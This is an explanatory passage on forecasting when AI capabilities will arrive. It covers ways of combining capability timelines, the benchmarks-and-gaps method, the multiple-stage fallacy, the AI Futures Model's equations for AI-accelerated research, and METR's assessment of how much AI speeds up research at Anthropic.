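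## Combining the dates of several capabilities

To estimate when an AI will be able to keep the joinery's books, a forecaster has to combine separate timelines for computer use, judgement, learning from experience and persistent agency into one date. The result depends heavily on whether the capabilities mature in sequence or side by side, and on how strongly their dates are correlated. One of the forecasts behind AI 2027 added up the time needed to close a list of gaps and probably arrived at too early a date. Another well-known estimate multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and arrived at a probability close to zero.

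### Adding durations or taking the latest date

Some capabilities have to wait for others. For example, developers can't easily train an AI on month-long bookkeeping jobs until it can operate the accounting software. If every capability had to wait for the one before, the forecaster would add their durations. If all four mature side by side, the AI bookkeeper arrives when the slowest one does:

in sequence: T = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄

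side by side: T = max(D₁, D₂, D₃, D₄)

Suppose an AI bookkeeper needs four capabilities and that, from the end of 2026, computer use takes one more year to mature, persistent agency two, judgement three and learning from experience four. If they develop one after another, they take ten years and the bookkeeper arrives at the end of 2036, whereas if they all develop at the same time, it arrives at the end of 2030. A mixture is more realistic. For example, if only persistent agency has to wait for computer use, those two take three years together, and the bookkeeper still arrives at the end of 2030 because learning from experience takes four.

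The arrangement also determines how much a delay matters. If the capabilities are developed in sequence, a year's delay to any of them delays the bookkeeper by a year. If they are developed side by side, persistent agency could arrive two years late without delaying the bookkeeper, but any delay to learning would delay the bookkeeper by the same amount.

Forecasters rarely know how long each capability will take to mature, and they can't simply combine the median dates. Suppose an AI bookkeeper needs four capabilities that mature independently, each with a median date of 2030. The chance that all four have matured by then is one in sixteen, or about 6%. The median date for the bookkeeper is the later year by which each capability has an 84% chance of having matured, since 0.84⁴ is about one half.

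Adding the medians of several gaps between capabilities underestimates the total because delays are lopsided. A gap expected to last six months might last three years, but it can't be shorter than zero. For example, suppose two independent gaps are each equally likely to last 1, 6 or 36 months. Each has a median of 6 months, which suggests a total of 12. But five of the nine possible combinations last 37 months or longer, so the median total is 37 months. With smoother distributions, the sum of the medians is still too low, but by less. Forecasters therefore have a computer draw a random duration for each gap, add them up, and repeat this thousands of times.

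### How much dependence matters

Suppose each of the four capabilities has a 60% chance of maturing by 2030. The chance that all four do could be anywhere from 13%, if they are independent, to 60%, if they are perfectly correlated. It could be below 13% if progress in one came at the expense of another.

| How the four capabilities are related | Chance that all four mature by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 13% |
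| Progress is either fast or slow for all of them | 33% |
| Correlation of 0.7 between each pair | 37% |
| They rise and fall together | 60% |

In the "fast or slow" case, the forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. Each capability has a 90% chance of maturing if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow, which averages 60%. If computer use matures, fast progress looks more likely, and the chance that judgement matures rises to 75%. If both mature, the chance for the third capability is 84%, and if all three mature, the chance for the fourth is 88%. Multiplying 60%, 75%, 84% and 88% gives the 33% in the table. Using 60% for all four would give too low a figure, because each success makes the others more likely.

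AI capabilities are likely to arrive early or late together, since they depend on the same computing power, money and training methods. Lifland gives another reason in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). Forecasters don't know how much capability a given amount of computing power and research will produce. If coding were fully automated within a year, this would suggest that capabilities require less of both than expected, so later milestones should also come sooner.

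The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) shows this effect. In 17% of its simulations, once research is fully automated, AI's research ability accelerates at least as sharply as it did in the AI 2027 model. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the figure is 35%. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is real, because if coding takes a long time to automate, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make the next stage extremely fast.

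Dependence has a different effect on capabilities that mature in sequence. In the example with two gaps, suppose that both are short, both medium or both long. The total is then equally likely to be 2, 12 or 72 months. The average is still about 29 months, but the median falls from 37 to 12, and the chance of a 72-month wait rises from one in nine to one in three. A forecaster who treats such gaps as independent will therefore underestimate the chances of both a very early and a very late arrival.

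### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder using both the time-horizon extension described earlier and a method called benchmarks and gaps. For the latter, they first forecast when AI would master a test of research engineering, then estimated how much longer it would take to get from there to real work at an AI company.

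The test was RE-Bench, whose tasks include writing programs to train AI models and making existing code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, while the best AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 if it could submit the best of several attempts. They counted the test as saturated at 1.5, about what they thought the best human would average. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of about 2 reached that score in 2026. They then adjusted the date by judgement. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

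Next, they listed the gaps between an AI that saturates RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own estimates. The table gives each forecaster's median in months, at the pace of AI progress in 2024.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
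| Engineering complexity | Work in programs of up to 500,000 lines or more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact work that AI companies do | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
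| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones and adds a requirement, so an AI can't reach a later milestone before an earlier one. The forecasters can therefore add up the gaps even if researchers work on several at once, but each estimate should then cover only the time that remains after the AI has crossed the earlier gaps. Lifland tried to allow for this by shortening the feedback gap, because an AI that can handle huge software projects must already have learned to cope with a good deal of poor feedback.

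The forecasters had little data for most of the gaps. For feedback loops, Jurkovic compared AI's results on METR's tidier and messier tasks. In February 2025, the best AI succeeded on messy tasks shorter than an hour at a rate that AI had passed on tidy ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. He still estimated a gap of only 3 months because he expected an AI with a longer time horizon to have already closed about half the lag, and he thought training on easily checked tasks might carry over to others.

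FutureSearch made this gap six times as long, partly because AI agents used RE-Bench's automatic scoring about 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts used it 3.4 times an hour. Later evidence supports a longer gap. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four research tasks in 2026, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to experts fell by about half.

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch explains that it roughly agreed with the other forecasters about when AI would saturate RE-Bench. Its later date for the superhuman coder therefore came mostly from larger estimates of the gaps between those two milestones.

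The simulation worked as follows:

1. It drew a date for the saturation of RE-Bench.
2. It drew a length for each gap. Except for the time-horizon gap, which had its own simulation, these came from lognormal distributions, which can't go below zero and have a long tail of high values. The lengths had a correlation of 0.7, because an AI that finds one gap hard to cross will probably find the others hard too.
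3. It added the gaps together.
4. It converted the total into calendar time, allowing for AI to speed up research and for investment to grow more slowly from about 2028 or 2029.
5. It subtracted a few months, typically about one, because AI companies have better models internally than they have released.

The long tails of these estimates can add years to a forecast. Lifland's 80% range was 0.8 to 45 months for feedback loops and 1 to 48 months for cost and speed. If all six lognormal gaps were at the top of their ranges, they would total 151 months, or more than twelve years. If the gaps were independent, the chance of all six reaching or exceeding the top of their ranges would be one in a million, but with a correlation of 0.7 it is far higher.

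Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, with an 80% range from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. The most likely year in Lifland's results was 2027, earlier than his median, because his distribution had a long tail of later dates. A forecaster could therefore defend a scenario set in 2027 as one of the most likely while still expecting a later date.

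Adding 42.5 months to Lifland's median for saturation, which was around the end of 2026, gives mid-2030, much later than the simulation's date. The simulation gave an earlier date mainly because AI increasingly sped up its own development. The blogger titotal, who reviewed the model's code, later pointed out a bug that had exaggerated this effect and made the median about nine months earlier. In May 2025, Lifland had already moved his median to March 2030 after improving other parts of the model.

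At that time he trusted benchmarks and gaps more than time-horizon extension, because it listed the obstacles separately, while time-horizon extension accounted for them only by requiring a longer time horizon. He and his colleagues have since abandoned much of it. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they basically agree with titotal that the RE-Bench stage had no point, and blame time pressure. They still had to guess the time horizon and doubling time at saturation, so they might as well have started from the present. Their newer model has no RE-Bench stage and replaces the list of gaps with a single optional gap.

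Listing the gaps separately lets people argue about each one. Because the forecast did so, readers could see that FutureSearch disagreed with the other forecasters mainly about feedback, engineering complexity, cost and unknown obstacles. But the precise medians for seven gaps made the forecast look better supported than it was.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Multiplying probabilities can produce the opposite error. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The judges of the competition they wrote the essay for put the chance at roughly 10% to 45%.

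| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for work equal to a human's | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
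| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Critics of such estimates call this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the 2016 Republican nomination, each with a 50% chance, which gives less than 2% overall. When Trump had passed four stages, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%. The Alignment Forum version of the entry, *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, points out that the market's figure might correspond to 80% for one stage and 90% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident beforehand.

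The objection is that people tend to estimate each step's probability without assuming, as they should, that the earlier steps have succeeded. According to the objection, they also overlook other routes to the same result, and they avoid very high probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. The blogger jefftk, summarising the objection in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky had used jefftk's own estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, as an egregious example of the fallacy.

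Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if every step is necessary and the conditional probabilities are correct. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that critics can also make the reverse mistake of adding up the probabilities of many routes to the same result. Adding three routes with a 30% chance each gives 90%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 66% if they are independent and 30% if they succeed or fail together.

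Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but argued that their steps were broad enough to cover the alternatives and that they had used conditional probabilities properly. For instance, they assumed that a world close to transformative AI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, but thought it would also face a higher risk of war and regulation as countries and workers reacted to the threat. They were right to consider both effects, because one success doesn't always make the next more likely.

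Their answer still depended on some individual estimates that now look wrong, most importantly the 16% for cost. They expected an AI to need roughly as much computation as a human brain, give or take four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and computer hardware to become at most about a hundred times as efficient within 15 years. Kokotajlo writes in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that their median for the computation needed to run such an AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which he thought was far too high.

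The price of running AI at a given level of performance has since fallen much faster than better hardware alone would allow. Lifland and Jurkovic note that GPT-4o mini, released roughly a year and a half after the original GPT-4, performed about as well on benchmarks and cost at least a hundred times less. In Jaffe and Sherburn's 2026 tests of AI research, a run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 3% as much as a run with a human expert. The cost step is therefore largely complete for the kinds of computer work that AI can already do.

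On the learning step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that many skills take people years of trial and error, one attempt after another. Reinforcement learning now gets around much of this in coding and mathematics, but it works less well for most of what a new bookkeeper learns on the job.

The other steps are still unresolved. No AI can yet do nearly all valuable work, so the algorithms are still incomplete, and cheap, capable robots don't yet exist in large numbers. Wars, regulation and the other possible derailments could still cause delays before 2043.

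If a forecaster treats the cost and learning steps as certain and leaves the rest unchanged, the result rises from 0.4% to 6%. The probability of the chips and electricity step should also rise, because an AI that needs less computation needs fewer chips. Setting that step to 80% brings the result to 11%. Even if every other step were certain, the possible derailments would limit the result to 38%. The derailment probabilities should also depend on when the technical steps succeed, since a war in 2040 can't prevent something that happened in 2033.

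The estimate was therefore too low largely because of mistakes about technology, which multiplying the probabilities compounded. Raising the cost step from 16% to 80% would have made the estimate five times as high. The strict target also lowers the result, because an AI that did all office work but no plumbing would not count, even though it would greatly affect the joinery's bookkeeper.

### When one capability covers for another

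A list of required capabilities can be wrong because an AI may find a way around one of them. Stored notes might do the work of learning from experience, for example. The forecaster then needs the earlier of two dates for that capability, and the latest date overall:

T = max(computer use, judgement, persistent agency, min(learning, notes))

In the example at the start of this section, learning would take four years and judgement three, so the AI bookkeeper would arrive after four. If after two years notes became good enough to replace learning, the bookkeeper would arrive only one year sooner, because judgement would still take three.

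Kokotajlo thinks this kind of substitution could matter for AI research. In the AI Futures Project's account of its 2025 model, he says the two limitations of current AI he finds most plausible are in continual learning and data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. But he doubts that AI needs human-level ability in either to speed up research dramatically. Managing huge collections of files, regularly updating the model and quickly training it on new tasks might make up for poor continual learning. Learning from all the copies of an AI in use might make up for needing more examples than a person does.

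These substitutes suit an AI company better than a joinery with one set of accounts, because the AI company can retrain a model for its own research and run thousands of copies on similar work.

A substitute helps less if it depends on the same progress as the capability it replaces. Suppose learning and note-taking each have a 60% chance of being good enough by 2030. The chance that at least one is good enough is 84% if they are independent, but only 60% if they always succeed or fail together. Both require an AI to recognise what is worth keeping, so the dates when they become good enough are probably correlated.

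Weakness in some capabilities limits progress more as other capabilities improve. In the summer 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead suggests that narrow technical skill may need to be matched by good reasoning about what is true and by AI that does what its users want. If these two improve more slowly than technical skill, further gains in technical skill will add less and less, and the trend in coding uplift could slow.

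### Gaps that nobody listed

Forecasters can only estimate the gaps they have thought of. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that this has made the benchmarks-and-gaps method unreliable in the past, because people have poor intuitions about what a job requires and discover more gaps once AI has crossed the original ones. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal, though it concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. Computer use is a recent example. AI passed the human baseline on OSWorld's short tasks, but longer tasks then showed that it missed messages and dropped instructions.

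Lifland and Jurkovic tried to allow for this with an entry for other gaps. It made up 13% of the sum of Lifland's medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Lifland evidently didn't think it was enough, because his overall median was 2030 although the model's was December 2028. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. He still lengthens the newer model's timelines for the same reason, but by less, because he and his colleagues have tested it more thoroughly.

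Halstead makes a similar adjustment by widening the range. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, mostly to allow for things the model leaves out. To allow for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence, he also has a quarter of his simulations take at least six months to get from an Automated Coder to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, even if the model predicts a faster transition. Lifland and colleagues had recently found one such step missing from their model, which was the time companies need to retrain an AI with new algorithms.

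A capability missing from the forecaster's list adds its full development time to the forecast if capabilities must be developed one after another, but if they are developed in parallel, it causes a delay only if it takes longer than all the others. The joinery's AI may well need a fifth capability that nobody has named, but this won't cause a delay if that capability matures before learning from experience does.

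Forecasters also fail to list shortcuts. For example, AI has reached week-long tasks without the breakthrough in continual learning that some people thought it would need. An allowance for unknown obstacles should therefore widen the range of dates at both ends, even if it mostly pushes the median later.

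## When AI speeds up its own development

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this makes research faster, new capabilities will arrive earlier than past trends suggest, and some of them will make research faster still. A forecaster who draws up separate timelines for computer use, judgement, learning from experience and persistent agency will miss this effect, because reaching one milestone can make later ones arrive sooner.

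Suppose AI has four stages of progress left, and each would take human researchers two years without AI's help. By the end of each stage, AI has become good enough to speed up the next.

| Stage | Pace of research | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human pace | 24 months |
| 2 | 1.5 times as fast | 16 months |
| 3 | 3 times as fast | 8 months |
| 4 | 8 times as fast | 3 months |

The four stages take 51 months instead of 96. The first two take 40 months and the last two take 11, although each pair contains the same amount of progress. A forecaster who expected the pace of stage 2 to continue would have allowed 32 months for the last two.

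The same effect could bring forward the joinery's AI bookkeeper. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper depended on AI that could learn from experience, which took four years to develop, until the end of 2030. If AI doubled the pace of research after two years, the remaining two years of work would take one, and the bookkeeper would arrive at the end of 2029. This assumes the delay comes from research. Faster research would not shorten the year a cautious owner might spend checking the AI's accounts.

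### When coding becomes free

A simple bound shows why AI that is excellent at coding may still speed up research only modestly. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding instant, a ten-week project takes five weeks. Her output at most doubles, however good the code is. More generally:

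speed-up = 1/(1 − c + c/s)

If coding is half the work of AI research and the other half goes no faster, coding ten times as fast speeds up the research by a factor of 1.8, and coding a hundred times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 1.98. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work.

The bound assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code. When code takes little effort to write, researchers may test five versions of an idea or build tools they would once have done without. METR notes that Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. If coding had taken half their time and every project still needed the same amount of code, that figure could have doubled at most.

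Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code implies that AI coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' output. In the simplest such calculation, output depends equally on code and on everything else, so eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may ask for code they hardly need. If only half of the new code were as useful as the old, the same calculation would give a doubling of output.

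Once AI automates coding, computing power and judgement about which experiments to run (research taste) limit research more. A company tests many of its ideas by training a model, which occupies the same chips for the same time whoever wrote the code. An AI with better research taste learns more from those chips by choosing more informative experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the TasteVal tests. Forecasts of what happens after coding is automated therefore depend mostly on how fast AI's research taste improves.

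### How the AI Futures Model works

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was a forerunner of the AI Futures Model. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the model used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train AGI. It then divided research on software and chips into many tasks and projected how much further AI had to improve to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Each automated task added to the research effort, which improved the software and helped automate the next task. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

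The AI Futures Model of December 2025 keeps this feedback but replaces the brain comparison with a trend in AI's measured performance, at first METR's time horizon. It projects the leading company's computing power and human workforce, and works out how much AI labour adds to them. A simplified version of its logic has three equations:

E = C × S

R = T × K^(1−a) × L^a

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

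In the first, E is effective compute, the product of training compute, C, and software efficiency, S.

In the second equation, R is research effort, which depends on research taste (T), computing power for experiments (K) and coding labour from people and AI (L). The exponent a sets how much labour matters compared with computing power.

The third equation turns research effort into better software. In it, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a larger β means that each further improvement takes more effort. The feedback arises because, as effective compute grows, the company gets better AI coders and better AI taste, which raise L and T.

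The model has three stages:

1. **Automating coding** ends with the Automated Coder, which the model allows to use 5% of the company's computing power. Its date starts from the time-horizon projection described earlier. The date moves later if chips, investment, energy or recruitment run short, and earlier if AI speeds up research along the way.
2. **Automating research taste** ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. This stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, or if AI's taste is already good when it starts and improves quickly.
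3. **Takeoff** is the period after AI has fully automated research. In some simulations, AI goes from there to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fizzles out and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

The project's test for superintelligence requires an AI to be twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks.

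In the third stage, a great deal depends on whether better taste can keep accelerating research by itself, without more computing power or better coding. Suppose taste improves in proportion to S^γ, where γ measures how quickly taste improves as the software does. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(γ−β). Each time taste doubles, S has grown by a factor of 2^(1/γ), so the next doubling takes b times as long as the last, where:

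b = 2^(β/γ − 1)

If b is below 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If b is above 1, ideas get harder faster than taste improves, and the doublings get longer. The project's median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for γ, so b is about 1.2. In AI 2027's model, b was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the difference is large:

| Value of b | Time for five doublings |
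|---|---|
| 0.7, as in AI 2027 | 17 months |
| 1 | 30 months |
| 1.2, the later model's median | 45 months |

The median value of b is fairly close to the tipping point of 1. It would fall to 1 if taste improved 27% faster relative to software. In 38% of the project's simulations, b is below 1. For the median to fall to AI 2027's value of 0.7, taste would have to improve 2.6 times as fast relative to software.

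The project estimated this rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. TasteVal has since tested research taste more directly, but its two measures give such different rates of improvement that a forecaster could use them to argue for either side of the tipping point.

If b is above 1, taste alone would not be enough to produce a fast takeoff. One could still happen, because a company's computing power keeps growing and better coding still helps a little.

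The date of the Automated Coder is sensitive to a different assumption, how the time horizon grows. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth delayed the date by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models brought it forward to 2030.

### The first forecasts and AI 2027

With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model's median was about 2029. He kept that date but widened the range on both sides. Both have since changed their dates.

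The model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design and manufacturing and on the wider economy. Those effects would take longer to matter but could make a large difference within three years.

These forecasts were later than those behind AI 2027. For the superhuman coder, the older time-horizon method gave January 2027 with median settings and superexponential growth. The new model gave December 2031. The project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

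| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from correcting an assumption the forecasters had not noticed. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the new one, it grows twice as fast at first, but researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner and the growth rate falls back.

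The rest came from how the old model estimated the research speed-up in the years before the superhuman coder. In that model, an AI halfway to that coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, provided half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made research four times as fast, an AI halfway there would make it twice as fast. In the new model, more of the speed-up comes late. A bug in the old code accounted for about half of this second correction.

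The project says that these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. They were sensible corrections, and the old treatment of diminishing returns was plainly wrong. Less than a year later, though, evidence from Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up research a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the acceleration several months ahead of the one in AI 2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that succeeds it.)

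### METR's study of Anthropic

That evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

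METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

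Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change of pace, but that this explanation no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because the company tunes its models less closely to the tests than others do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration came from that low starting point.

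METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

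Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted items. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

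METR took no payment for the study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These arrangements matter because readers have to rely on METR's judgement to an unusual degree. But METR could publish the test-score estimate and its range, and that part of the case doesn't depend on the hidden evidence.

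Anthropic's private view was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

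The factor of two matters because it is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, interprets METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that it is plausible the company's models had crossed it by mid-July, and agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

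### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works backwards from the doubling:

1. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better software. If each normally contributes half of the growth and training compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
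2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. After months at the higher pace, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be about 10.

A tenfold speed-up in her sense is more valuable than a tenfold increase in staff. It is as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed outside the company. Anthropic employees informally report a 12-fold speed-up from their internal models, close to her estimate. The match is encouraging, but each step leaves enough leeway that a reported speed-up of 5 or 15 would also have seemed consistent.

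Anthropic had earlier reasoned very differently. When its employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview in April, the company said that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, predicting that a 40-fold acceleration in labour would produce much more than a doubling.

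Different values of the exponent a in the model's second equation can represent the disagreement. This exponent sets how much labour matters compared with computing power for experiments. The table assumes that software normally provides half of overall progress and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

| Speed-up in labour | Overall pace if labour and experiments matter equally (a = 0.5) | Overall pace if experiments matter more (a = 0.3) |
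|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.13 times | 1.08 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 40 times | 3.7 times | 2.0 times |

Anthropic's claim fits an exponent of about 0.3, while Cotra's calculation uses 0.5. We can't use METR's result to choose between them unless we know how much faster the researchers actually work, and most of the evidence on that is self-reported.

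People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. Todd points to METR research in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey about AI provided little evidence on the level of risk, because of its small sample and the way the company framed its questions. In a later survey, one of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, but Anthropic suspected that such answers would become less favourable after further discussion.

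Self-reported gains also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's (2026) survey of AI users, respondents thought AI made them 3 times as fast at the median, but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they had the earlier research on overestimation in mind.

Outside estimates were lower still. Just before the announcement of Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. According to the table, a speed-up of that size would hardly affect overall progress. An increase from 1.6 to 10 in about half a year would be extraordinary, so either the early estimate was too low, the later one is too high, or the newest models changed the work a great deal.

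Experiments could settle this better than surveys, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) reports that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down and that newer ones speed them up materially, but its trial understated the gain because developers were reluctant to work without AI. METR quotes one of them comparing the old way of working to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

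Exaggerated self-reports would change the explanation for METR's main finding but not undermine the finding itself, which comes from test scores. If Anthropic's researchers are really only four times as fast, either labour matters more than Cotra assumes or something other than AI caused more of the acceleration.

### Will research run into a bottleneck?

A shortage of computing power for experiments is the most common reason to expect the acceleration to fade. As labour becomes abundant, each extra unit adds less, and eventually researchers, human or AI, are waiting for chips. Davidson, who wrote the 2023 takeoff model, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the result at Anthropic rules out the strictest version of this view. Extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace, which could not have happened if experiments had been a hard limit from the start. He adds that the result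 doesn't rule out a bottleneck that tightens later, which was always the more plausible version.

The equations above can't represent a late bottleneck, because a fixed exponent means a tenfold increase in labour always raises research effort by the same proportion. If the exponent falls as labour grows, a forecaster who estimated it from 2026 data would predict too much acceleration in 2028.

Software progress may also depend on growth in training compute, a limit that better experiments can't remove. Davidson notes that some algorithms may emerge, or become useful, only at a larger scale of training. If so, a company with brilliant AI researchers but no new chips could run out of useful things to discover.

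Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence from people who saw the internal data, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding also covers only a year, and the later stages of a takeoff would need far more labour than Anthropic has now.

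Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives both sides some support. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, so speeding up software research matters a great deal. But he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

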